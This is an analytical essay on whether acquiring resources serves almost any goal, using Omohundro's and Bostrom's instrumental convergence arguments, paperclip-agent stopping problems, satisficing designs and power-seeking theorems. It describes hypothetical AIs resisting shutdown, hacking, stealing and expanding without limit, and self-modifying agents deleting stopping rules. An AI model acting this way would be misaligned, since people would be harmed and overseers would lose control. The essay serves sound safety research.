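# Is acquiring resources useful for almost any goal? The claim and its counterexamples

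## The claim about resources and four ways to read it

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different aims will tend to want some of the same things as means to those aims. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal, as a person with a toothache wants a dentist's appointment. An instrumental goal is convergent if it serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual candidates are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

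"Resources" here means physical resources: space, time, matter and usable energy, along with whatever gives access to them, such as money, weapons and computing power. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that more of these would help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea at greater length in 2012. Both meant it as a warning about artificial intelligence. If more resources help with nearly every goal, a capable AI would seek them whatever its final goal, and people already hold most of those within reach.

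Critics point out that guerrillas with very few resources have beaten very rich armies, and that most people stop accumulating resources long before anything forces them to. The claim that "more resources help with almost any goal" can mean at least four different things, and whether these objections work depends on which one is meant.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He posted the paper in November 2007, and the version in the conference proceedings, Omohundro (2008), opens with a seemingly harmless example, a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) says he expects a sufficiently powerful chess robot to resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. He also expects it to break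 into other computers, copy itself onto them and steal resources.

The robot doesn't have to be programmed to be greedy for this to happen. Pursuing any goal takes computation or physical action, and all computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro therefore wrote in the 2008 paper that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*). In the talk, he added that such a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts while getting resources.

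*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest list of what the robot would do. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to hack computers and rob banks. It would rather get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Most matter and energy is in space, so it has a reason to explore space. When someone else owns what it needs, Omohundro lists the options as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and a goal that mentions only chess includes no penalty for murder.

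He calls these tendencies "drives", by which he means that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". An AI whose designers deliberately gave it a distaste for acquisition is therefore not a counterexample to his claim. His wording also leaves room for other kinds of exceptions. In 2008 he wrote "almost any goal", and in 2013 he wrote "most goals" and said that better outcomes "usually" follow from more resources.

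### Expected utility and marginal value

Omohundro takes his model of an agent from economics. The agent assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes it likes more. Economists call the rule that assigns these numbers a utility function. The agent seldom knows what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and a rational agent in this sense picks the action with the highest total.

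To explain why an AI would behave like this, Omohundro gave the example in the talk of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will travel in circles, spending time and energy, even though each leg of the trip looks like an improvement. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot get stuck in such a loop. Omohundro argued that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, if the repair did not take too many resources.

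An example with invented numbers shows how resources affect expected utility. A chess robot has time for 100 games and assigns a utility of 1 to each win and 0 to any other result. On its present computer it wins 60% of the time, so its expected utility is 60. It could instead use the time of ten games to get a second computer, which would raise its winning rate to 80%. That leaves 90 games at 80%, or 72 expected wins, so it gets the second computer. A third would take the time of another ten games and raise the rate only to 85%. Eighty games at 85% make 68 expected wins, fewer than 72, so the robot stops at two computers.

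If the robot had received the computers as gifts, with no games lost, the second would have added 20 wins and the third another 5. These gains are the computers' marginal values. A resource's marginal value is what one more unit adds, given what the agent already has. Marginal value usually falls as the agent's stock grows, because a sensible agent puts its first units to their best uses. If a fourth computer added nothing, the robot would have reached satiation, the point beyond which more of a resource does nothing for the goal.

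The robot had not reached satiation when it stopped at two computers. It would have wanted a third if it were free, but the price was too high. Much of the argument about real cases depends on distinguishing an agent that has no use for more resources from one that could use more but finds them too expensive.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credits Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because he thinks it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This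 wording is more careful than his lead-in to the thesis, where he refers to almost any final goal and almost any intelligent agent.

Bostrom begins his section on resources with people, who usually seek far more than their biological needs require. They do this partly for comfort and convenience, but he thinks much of the excess has social motives. People accumulate and display wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Perhaps less commonly, someone wants more for an altruistic project or an expensive private one.

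A superintelligence (an AI whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) with no others to impress would have none of these social motives, but Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that it might therefore settle for enough hardware to run its own mind and perhaps some virtual scenery. He gives two reasons, one about what resources are worth and one about what it takes to acquire them.

The value of resources depends on what their owner can make from them, which depends on technology. A tonne of rock on a distant moon is worth nothing to anyone alive today, but an agent with mature technology could turn it into almost anything. Bostrom's examples include computers that let the agent think faster and for longer, more living beings (physical or simulated), backup systems, and defences around whatever the agent values. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. In terms of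 the chess example, better technology keeps the marginal value of resources from falling to zero because it keeps creating new uses for them.

The less effort it takes to acquire resources, the smaller the benefit needed to justify acquiring them. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. An agent that can build one such probe can reach a large part of the observable universe with a single launch, provided nobody else lives there. His test case is an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a use for the rest of the cosmos, because it could build computers there to work out better ways of running the planet, and ever stronger defences to protect it. Each improvement would bring less benefit than the last, but acquisition would also keep getting easier, so Bostrom thinks the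 process "might well continue indefinitely".

A footnote deals with an agent that cares less about the future than about the present. For this agent, a benefit t years away counts for only δ^t of its full value, where δ is between 0 and 1. A probe launched in year t uses resources worth c and brings in resources worth v, so the launch's value today is δ^t × (v − c). This ignores the delay between launch and payoff, which only multiplies v by a constant. As t grows, the launch's value shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so impatience doesn't give the agent a date at which to stop launching probes.

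The footnote only assumes that v stays above c. Under steeply diminishing returns, v falls with every round, so the agent continues only if c falls enough to stay below it. The whole case for endless acquisition therefore depends on the claim that costs fall. Self-copying probes make that claim plausible for collecting matter. Bostrom says less about the cost of using the matter, although in his section on technology he counts the costs of learning to use a new tool and integrating it with old ones.

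He concludes from this that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent singleton to seek unlimited resources. He uses "singleton" to mean an agent that faces no significant rivals and can set global policy alone. He pictures a sphere of infrastructure growing outward from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carries everything else out of reach.

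Bostrom immediately adds exceptions to that picture. Agents without the technology to acquire resources efficiently, or to convert them into something useful, "may often find it not cost-effective to invest any present resources" in getting more. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. A latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything. He also admits that nobody yet fully understands the strategic questions facing a superintelligence that cannot rule out the existence of others, and that these questions may require important qualifications to his examples.

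These exceptions cover nearly every agent that has ever lived. No person, company or army can convert raw matter into whatever it likes, and almost all of them have rivals. So human frugality can't refute what Bostrom says about a singleton, and human greed can't confirm it, since by his account greed comes largely from motives a singleton would lack. Human cases are a fair test of the broader claim people usually repeat, which is that more resources help any agent with almost any goal.

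### Four readings

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom divides the claim up, and the names below are not theirs.

1. The free-resource claim: extra resources that cost nothing help with almost any goal.
2. The worth-the-cost claim: for almost any goal, getting more resources repays what the getting costs.
3. The no-limit claim: for almost any goal, it pays to go on acquiring without end.
4. The resource-advantage claim: in a conflict, the side with more resources gets its way.

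The no-limit claim is the strongest of the three that concern a single agent. If acquiring more resources is always worth the cost, it is worth the cost now, and resources worth acquiring at a cost would also help if they were free. A counterexample to the free-resource claim therefore also refutes the worth-the-cost and no-limit claims, while a counterexample to the no-limit claim may not refute the other two. The resource-advantage claim is separate because it compares two agents, while the others compare the same agent with more and fewer resources.

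An everyday case of the free-resource claim is a student who gets an extra half-hour in an exam. She may find a mistake, and if she has already finished, she can go home, so the extra time cannot hurt her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper, states the claim formally. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. Suppose the old plans keep their value and stay available without extra expense or effort, and the goal and the surroundings do not change. Then the best the agent can expect from Π₂ is at least as good as the best it can expect from Π₁, because the agent can still choose any plan in Π₁, just as the student can still go home early.

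But "at least as good" includes "exactly as good", so the result shows only that free resources never hurt, not that they help. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly calls the formal support for resource acquisition "more tenuous", because the idea that general-purpose resources help with any end is an idealisation. Mathematicians have since proved theorems relevant to the "almost any" part of the claim, using agents with randomly drawn goals, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much such theorems show.

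A counterexample to the free-resource claim needs an agent that, judged by its own goals, gains nothing or loses when it receives extra resources freely and unconditionally. Such agents are surprisingly hard to find. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants just thirty-two paperclips could use spare resources to check its count. A gift of money that attracts burglars is not a counterexample, because money that brings harm with it isn't free in the relevant sense. A monk who wants to own nothing for its own sake does qualify, but he is one agent with an unusual goal, and the claim covers only "almost any" goal. Refuting it would require showing that goals like his, or goals that are already fully satisfied, make up a large share of all goals.

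The worth-the-cost claim also takes into account the downsides of acquiring resources. A man turns down a better-paid job because it would add two hours to his daily commute, and he wants those hours for his children. He would gladly take the higher salary if it came with his present job. The 2026 paper on AI and human extinction notes that actually acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and can provoke other people into responses that make the acquisition less valuable, and that the calculation should include all of this.

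Arbital also warns that a strategy can beat doing nothing and still be worse than the alternatives. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but it is a mistake if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. The article answers this concern about resources by arguing that "acquire resources" covers so many possible plans that the best plan is unlikely to lie entirely outside it. If an agent had to choose at the outset between gathering more resources at some point and never gathering any again, most goals would favour the former. That seems right, but it is a modest conclusion, because it leaves open how much the agent should gather and whether it should gather anything in its current situation.

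To count against the worth-the-cost claim, a case must show that even the best acquisition available to the agent would hinder its goal more than help it. Showing this for a single acquisition proves little, since a better one may have been available. The case must also depend on circumstances that many other goals would share. Bostrom already accepts that such circumstances exist, so finding them narrows the claim in a way he allows.

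A couple who have saved enough by sixty to live as they wish for the rest of their lives could work another ten years, but they retire. This looks like a counterexample to the no-limit claim. A defender could reply that the couple are making a mistake by their own standards, because a larger reserve would protect them against illness or a market crash. A defender could also reply that they stopped because ten more years of work is too much at sixty, and that they might continue if the money came more easily. The second reply doesn't save the no-limit claim as a claim about all agents, since this couple still do better by stopping. It does protect Bostrom's version, which is about agents that can acquire more with very little effort. A counterexample to his version needs an agent that reasons well, could have more with almost no effort, and still does better by stopping.

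The resource-advantage claim is the one that wars test. Suppose a developer owns every house on a street but one, and the owner of the last house refuses to sell. The developer has more money, better lawyers and more time, but he ends up building around her. A counterexample has to be a real conflict in which, as here, the richer side failed to get what it wanted. The comparison also has to be between the resources each side used in the conflict, which can be much less than what it owned. Because the claim describes a tendency, a single upset is weak evidence against it, and a run of upsets across many conflicts would be much stronger.

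A poor army's victory counts against the resource-advantage claim but not against the free-resource claim, because an army that wins with few rifles would very likely have been glad of more. If its commanders spent the war asking allies for weapons, they clearly wanted more, and the war is evidence for the free-resource claim. The worth-the-cost claim is about whether those weapons were worth the money or obedience the commanders gave in return.

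Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom needs the resource-advantage claim for the arguments above. Bostrom assumes that resources help with defence, but a wall can be worth building even if the side with the longer wall sometimes loses. If the side with more resources always won, that would even be reassuring about AI, because a new AI would start out with far less than humanity has. Cases where weak sides beat strong ones are therefore poor evidence against Omohundro's warning, since his chess robot begins as a weak side.

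## An agent that wants only thirty-two paperclips

In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to make thirty-two paperclips. This goal looks easy to finish because it should take a little wire and a few minutes. That makes it a better test of the no-limit claim than the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, since an agent with that goal can always use more wire.

Bostrom thinks that even this agent could go on acquiring resources for ever. After making the paperclips, it still can't be certain that there are thirty-two of them or that each one meets the specification. It can use spare resources to check repeatedly and fix any mistakes it finds. Each check does less good than the last, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom adds the condition that there be "no relevant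 cost to the agent of doing so".

Capping the value of paperclips wouldn't help, because this goal already has a cap. A thirty-third clip is worth nothing to the agent, but a little more certainty that it has thirty-two is always worth something. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that replies to the footnote, explains that some doubt always remains because a finite amount of evidence can't take a reasoner who follows the rules of probability from almost certain to completely certain.

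### What one more check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Bostrom's condition. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each check halves that chance. The first check then adds 0.005 to the expected value, the second 0.0025, and the nth 0.01/2ⁿ. The agent checks again only if it would gain more than it loses by checking.

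If making a check lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.0001, the sixth check is worth making because it adds about 0.00016. The seventh would add only about 0.00008, so the agent stops at six.

| Cost of each check | Checks made | Remaining chance of a miscount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 0.00001 | 9 | 1 in 51,200 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 1 in 819,200 |
| 0 | no limit | keeps shrinking, never 0 |

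Reducing the loss from each check tenfold adds only three or four checks. The agent would make a hundred checks only if the loss from each fell below about 8 × 10⁻³³. If the loss is the same for every check, the no-limit claim holds only if that loss is exactly zero.

Consumption rises this slowly because each check halves the doubt, but some doubts shrink more slowly. Suppose r units of resources leave a doubt of 0.01/r. The agent then stops when r is about √(0.01/c), where c is the cost of a unit. It uses 10 units when c is 0.0001 and 100 units when c is 0.000001. A lower cost raises this agent's consumption much more, but the agent still stops at any fixed cost above zero.

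The agent doesn't care about electricity or time for their own sake, so its only reason to avoid an action is the risk to the paperclips. A penalty of 0.0001 for a check means that the check adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, perhaps because handling the clips can bend one, or because the owner of a computer the agent has taken over may switch everything off. After thirty checks, the chance of a miscount is about one in a hundred billion. Seizing a city's power supply to reduce it further would add more risk than it removed unless nobody could possibly resist, which is roughly true for Bostrom's singleton but not for any agent with rivals.

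An agent's other goals can also give it reasons not to take resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that showing a resource would help with a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue the resource, or how much of it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent that wanted thirty-two paperclips and had even a mild dislike of harming people would have a reason not to make any check that harmed them. But if its second goal were instead to have as many staples as possible, it would stop checking paperclips and start collecting wire for staples. Thorstad's objection therefore requires goals that conflict with taking resources, not just goals that compete for them.

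### Protecting one planet

In the table, the effort needed for each check stays the same however many checks the agent makes. Bostrom's other case, the agent that cares only about its home planet but harvests the cosmos to improve and defend it, depends on resources taking less and less effort to acquire.

How many checks the agent makes depends on how fast the penalty for checking falls. Suppose the first check carries a penalty of 0.0001 and each later penalty is 10% smaller than the last. The agent then makes seven checks, one more than if the penalty stayed fixed. If the penalty instead halves with each check, the gain is always fifty times the penalty, so the agent never stops. The no-limit claim therefore requires the penalty to keep falling at least as fast as the gain, but not to reach zero.

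A self-copying probe might do better still, because Bostrom treats launching it as a one-time effort. After six checks, the paperclip agent still has a 1 in 6,400 chance of failure. A probe that made unlimited further checks possible would remove nearly all of that risk. If launching it added less risk than it removed, the agent would launch it and turn a large part of the universe into checking equipment. This is the strongest form of Bostrom's case, and it doesn't require the agent to value the extra resources highly.

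This argument requires that later copies have no downside. A faulty copy might come back and damage the home planet, and more copies mean more chances of a fault. If each copy adds even a tiny fixed risk, the benefit of one more eventually falls below it, and a sensible agent would build its probes to stop copying at that point. The agent would keep copying only if the risk per copy shrank as quickly as the benefit. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect that technology will let agents expand using few resources, but that isn't enough to meet this condition.

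Impatience doesn't set a date for an agent's last probe launch, as Bostrom's footnote on discounting shows, but it can be a reason never to start expanding if the benefits take too long to arrive. Suppose an agent values each year at 90% of the year before, and a probe takes fifty years to return anything useful. The benefit then counts for 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, of its full value, so it must be about 194 times the loss from launching the probe to justify the launch. If the paperclip agent lost 0.0001 by making its first check and had to wait that long for the check to do any good, it wouldn't make even that one. Bostrom accepts in another footnote that a very high discount rate could discourage a singleton from investing in technology.

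### Sure enough

The designers could set a threshold and require the agent to be at least 99.9% sure that it has made thirty-two paperclips. With the numbers above, it reaches that threshold after four checks. Its goal is then fully satisfied, so further checks add nothing, even if they use no resources.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the objection that the agent can't be certain that it is 99.9% sure, so it will start checking that instead. The paper answers that the agent can stop when it reaches 99.9%, whether or not it knows that it has. A thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees without first confirming that its thermometer works, and a stopping rule can operate the same way.

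This seems right for an agent that leaves its stopping rule alone. One commenter objects that an AI able to rewrite itself would delete the rule, because it still wants a higher chance of paperclips and the rule prevents it from pursuing that. The designers could avoid this by making the agent care only about reaching 99.9% confidence. But then the easiest way for it to succeed may be to fool itself into feeling confident, regardless of how many paperclips there are.

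### Agents that accept "good enough"

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets an aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) treats satisficing as more than a low-effort approximation to maximising, because reaching the aspiration level changes how the agent behaves, including how willing it is to take risks.

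Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, it has met its target and has no reason to count them again. But in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he argues that such an agent may be as dangerous as a maximiser. A maximiser's decisions always bring at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself has a simple way to reach its target: become a maximiser.

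A commenter gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips who is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one before the show.

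The example works only because Sally would otherwise miss her target. An agent that is already sure enough of getting its thirty-two paperclips gains nothing by changing. Another commenter notes that Sally could avoid the problem by choosing a plan in advance ("refuse the nine") instead of judging each offer as it comes. So Armstrong's argument supports a weaker claim than the one in his title.

Satisficers have a worse problem because "good enough" doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent will pick. Making four checks satisfies a 99.9% target, and so does filling the solar system with measuring equipment. Armstrong agrees in the comments that such an agent needs a way to break ties. He also considers requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target in future, but concludes that once it reached the target, it would blind itself or switch itself off to avoid learning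 anything that would lower its expected utility. Another commenter worries that a satisficer could build a second machine to gather resources for it, and that this machine would keep gathering them after the satisficer had met its target.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, from a project called SatisfIA, deals with the first problem by replacing "at least" with "exactly". The agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, so overshooting is also a failure. If the target is a 99.9% chance of success, a further check that would raise the chance to 99.99% is a mistake. The agent has no reason to acquire resources to reduce the remaining doubt, because that doubt is part of the target.

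An agent told to produce an expected thirty-two paperclips could, however, toss a coin and make either none or sixty-four. SatisfIA's researchers give a more alarming example, in which an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right average temperature. Their algorithm therefore looks for less extreme actions at each step. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. It proves that the agent will meet any achievable target range, provided that its model of the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. Many plans usually meet the target, so the designers can choose among them for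 safety. The proof shows that an agent can pursue a goal without maximising anything in the world, but it assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, and the paperclip agent's problem is that it can't be sure of this.

### Deadlines and side effects

Suppose the agent has to make thirty-two paperclips by noon. Nothing it does after noon can change whether the clips existed by then, so it has no reason to keep checking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that AI tools can often be understood as agents whose goals give them no incentive to continue beyond a certain time or amount of resources. Slow investments, such as a probe that takes fifty years to return anything, are also useless to an agent with a noon deadline.

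Until noon, the agent still has good reason to use free resources for checking, and the deadline may even encourage it to grab them quickly. After noon, it may doubt its clock. If it sees a one in a billion chance that noon hasn't come yet, another check still has some value, but only a billionth of what it had before. The rejoinder about remaining doubt then holds only if checking has almost no downside, because even a tiny risk of bending a paperclip would outweigh the benefit.

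Goals that penalise side effects work differently, because each use of resources lowers the agent's score. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to a later book by Bostrom, one reader proposes telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The reader argues that an AI unable to understand the second half of this instruction couldn't understand the first half either. Even if that is true, the designers also need the AI to care about the second half. They can't ban every disturbance, since making a paperclip uses up some metal. A penalty that grows with the disturbance is more workable. If it comes to 0.0001 per check, the agent's situation matches the second row of the table, and it stops after six checks.

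Remaining doubt is less of a threat if the agent is penalized for changing the world. The agent might want to check that it has disturbed nothing, but the checks would disturb things too and add to the penalty. The difficulty is deciding which changes to penalize. The penalty has to cover whatever the agent's helpers and copies do, or the agent will hand the work to them. If it covers every change in the world, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, but if it covers only the changes the agent causes, somebody has to work out which those are.

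Agents that stop are therefore possible, at least in theory, but the claim about resources covers almost any goal, so it matters how common such agents are. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, another forum post, argues that they are the norm. Its author expects that a search for a mind able to run a paperclip factory would find one that ran it well enough to pass the test and then shut down or sat idle. One commenter replies that any program that plans backwards from an outcome it wants could notice that power makes more outcomes possible. The author admits to having no rigorous argument, and neither side says how likely each kind of mind is. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and finds that even they lean towards choices that leave less to chance.

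## Agents with random goals: what the proofs show

Whether most possible agents would keep acquiring resources depends on how one counts agents. Several researchers have made the count exact by drawing an agent's goal at random, offering the agent a choice, and working out how often it takes the option with more power or resources.

Suppose a village fence will end up red, blue or green. A goal assigns each colour a utility between 0 and 1. One agent might score red at 1, blue at 0.5 and green at 0, while another scores green at 1 and the other two at 0. To draw a goal at random, we let a chance process pick the three numbers, and the choice of process affects how common each kind of agent is.

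Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* puts three conditions on the process. It can't favour any colour, so the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 are as likely to go to red, blue and green as to green, red and blue. It can't rule out any range of scores in advance. And it must have zero probability of producing an agent that scores all the colours equally, since such an agent would have no goal. These conditions represent ignorance about what an agent wants. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random.

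### Regions and relabelled rewards

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built an early model of this kind in 2015. As Tarsney describes it, the agent's world consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent's current allocation brings in.

An invented example shows why such an agent might gather resources it has no direct use for. The agent has 10 units and cares only about region A, but each unit it puts into region B comes back as two a step later. If it keeps everything in B for three steps, it has 80 units to spend in A instead of 10. This plan is better for any goal in A that benefits from more resources and can wait three steps. If each unit in B came back as half a unit, the agent would put nothing there. A model like this can support the worth-the-cost claim,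 but only where its rules let the agent get back more than it puts in. Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions can't show much about "a wide range of situations".

In 2021, Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a more general theorem, which Thorstad sets out in detail. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each state it visits, with later rewards counting for less. They make "most goals" exact by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning them to the states.

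Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to state A, and the right door lets the agent choose between states B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever state it enters. The rewards 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A gets the 5 in two of them, so the left door is best in two cases and the right door in four. The same is true of any three different numbers.

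Turner and colleagues' general result is about the paths open to the agent on each side. If the paths on one side include a relabelled copy of the paths on the other, at least as many reassignments favour the side with more paths as favour the other side. They also define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one, V*(s) is the most value the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the possible rewards. The first factor turns an endless stream of rewards into an average per step. In the example, the position behind the left door has a power of 3, the average reward in A. The position behind the right door has a power of 4⅓, the average of the better reward in B or C.

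A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, like the agent that chose the left door. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would tend to avoid being switched off. They then conjectured, without proof, that agents that care about the distant future would gain power by gathering resources at everyone else's expense.

If a free resource adds options and removes none, the theorem supports the claim that the resource is useful for most goals. It gives much weaker support to the claim that resources are worth a detour, because the paths after the detour must include a copy of the paths without it, with the same timing. A detour delays everything that follows, so when later rewards count for less, the paths after it no longer include such a copy.

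To apply the theorem to a trained AI system, we also have to assume that the system behaves nearly optimally for some reward, and that its training is about as likely to produce one assignment of rewards as another. Thorstad points out that the model contains no learning and no training environment, so we can't use the theorem to check whether the second assumption is true.

### Power as a choice of lotteries

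Tarsney drops the regions and the step-by-step rewards. The agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends at one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan it could follow assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney proves a different result for each of several meanings of "larger".

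The simplest meaning is inclusion, where the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does and at least one more. Suppose the weaker position lets the agent choose red or blue for the fence, and the stronger one adds green. Leaving ties aside, a third of random agents like green best, so they take the stronger position. The rest don't care which position they have and toss a coin, so two-thirds of all agents end up in the stronger position. Tarsney proves that inclusion always makes a random agent more likely than not to choose the stronger position, but inclusion alone doesn't guarantee that choice.

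Interiority is a more demanding condition, which requires the stronger position to extend the agent's options in every direction. Suppose an agent in the weaker position can raise any colour it likes to a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. In the stronger position, it can raise any colour to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. An agent that scores red, blue and green at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects a score of 0.625 from the weaker position and 0.85 from the stronger one. An agent that scores them at 1, 0.9 and 0.9 expects 0.95 from the weaker position and 0.98 from the stronger one. Every agent that prefers some colours to others gains from the stronger position, so an agent with random goals chooses it with probability 1.

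Tarsney's other two comparisons allow relabelling, as Turner's does. The idea is that power over red and power over blue should count equally if nobody knows which colour the agent wants.

| Stronger position compared with the weaker one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: has all its lotteries and more | Probably chooses the stronger position |
| Interiority: extends beyond them in every direction | Chooses the stronger position with probability 1 |
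| Permuted inclusion: has all its lotteries and more, after relabelling | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position, sometimes no more likely |
| Permuted interiority: extends beyond them in every direction, after relabelling | Probably chooses the stronger position |

Permuted inclusion is the weakest of the four because the extra lotteries may be useless to anyone who didn't already prefer the more powerful position. In Tarsney's example, one position offers a single lottery that gives red, blue and green chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice of two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping red and blue turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position has more power in this sense. But agents take the first position if they prefer red to blue and the second if they prefer blue to red, so random agents split evenly.

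Permuted interiority does produce a majority. In an example with yellow added to the possible colours, one position lets the agent choose red or blue, and the other gives it green or yellow by coin toss. If the process draws each score independently and evenly between 0 and 1, about 71% of agents take the position with the choice. The rest take the coin toss, including any agent that likes both green and yellow better than either red or blue.

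Gallow doubts that results about free power are interesting. He says free power is useful to an agent in the same sense that free birthday candles are, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry birthday candles. Tarsney replies that interiority also matters for power that isn't free, because an agent that strictly prefers the stronger position will accept at least some small risk to get it.

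How much risk an agent will accept depends on its goal. Suppose taking the 80% position carries some chance that the fence burns down, an outcome worth 0 to both of the agents above. The agent with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 accepts a risk of up to about 26%, while the agent with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 accepts only about 3%. For any fixed risk above zero, some agents will refuse it because they like their colours almost equally. Interiority therefore fully supports the free-resource claim, but for the worth-the-cost claim it implies only that agents will give up something to gain resources.

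### Where all-purpose resources fit

Survival fits inclusion fairly well, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by choosing to do nothing. Free information and other free resources never remove a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore them, as a student can ignore an extra half-hour in an exam.

A resource satisfies interiority only if it makes the agent better at bringing about whatever the agent might want. Red paint doesn't do this, and although money, energy and computing power come closer, Tarsney admits that they fit only as an idealisation. Money can buy any colour of paint, but an agent that spends the summer earning it can't spend that time painting. Tarsney accepts that nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities that the alternative leaves open, so real agents may never face two options that inclusion or interiority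 can rank. Tarsney still thinks the results could be a useful approximation, much as theorems about endlessly repeated games help explain games that end.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can correctly predict, for every process that satisfies the three conditions, which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. This includes rankings by a single measure of power, such as the agent's average ability to bring about an event.

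The proof uses two kinds of power over the fence. A veto rules out one colour and leaves the other two at 50% each. A boost raises one colour to 60% and leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that scores two colours at 1 and the third at 0 does better with the veto, which gives it an expected score of 1 instead of 0.8. An agent that scores one colour at 1 and the others at 0 does better with the boost, which gives it 0.6 instead of 0.5. Ruling out the worst outcome is therefore more useful to agents that are easy to please than raising the chance of the best one, and the reverse is true for agents that are hard to please.

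Between these extremes, an agent that scores its favourite colour at 1 and its least favourite at 0 prefers the veto if it scores the remaining colour above 1/3. If the process draws all scores independently and evenly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents choose the veto. If the process mostly produces agents that are hard to please, most choose the boost, and this process also satisfies Tarsney's three conditions. What most agents choose here therefore depends on how their goals are produced.

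### Near-absolute power

This difficulty mostly disappears if one option gives the agent almost complete control. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility can do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in the agent's expected utility.

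Suppose a position with near-absolute power lets the agent give its favourite colour a 98% chance and each of the others 1%. Every agent with a preference chooses this over the boost. If an agent scores its favourite colour 1 and its least favourite 0, it also chooses the position over the veto unless it scores its second colour above about 0.98. If scores are drawn evenly, about 98 agents in 100 choose the position over both alternatives.

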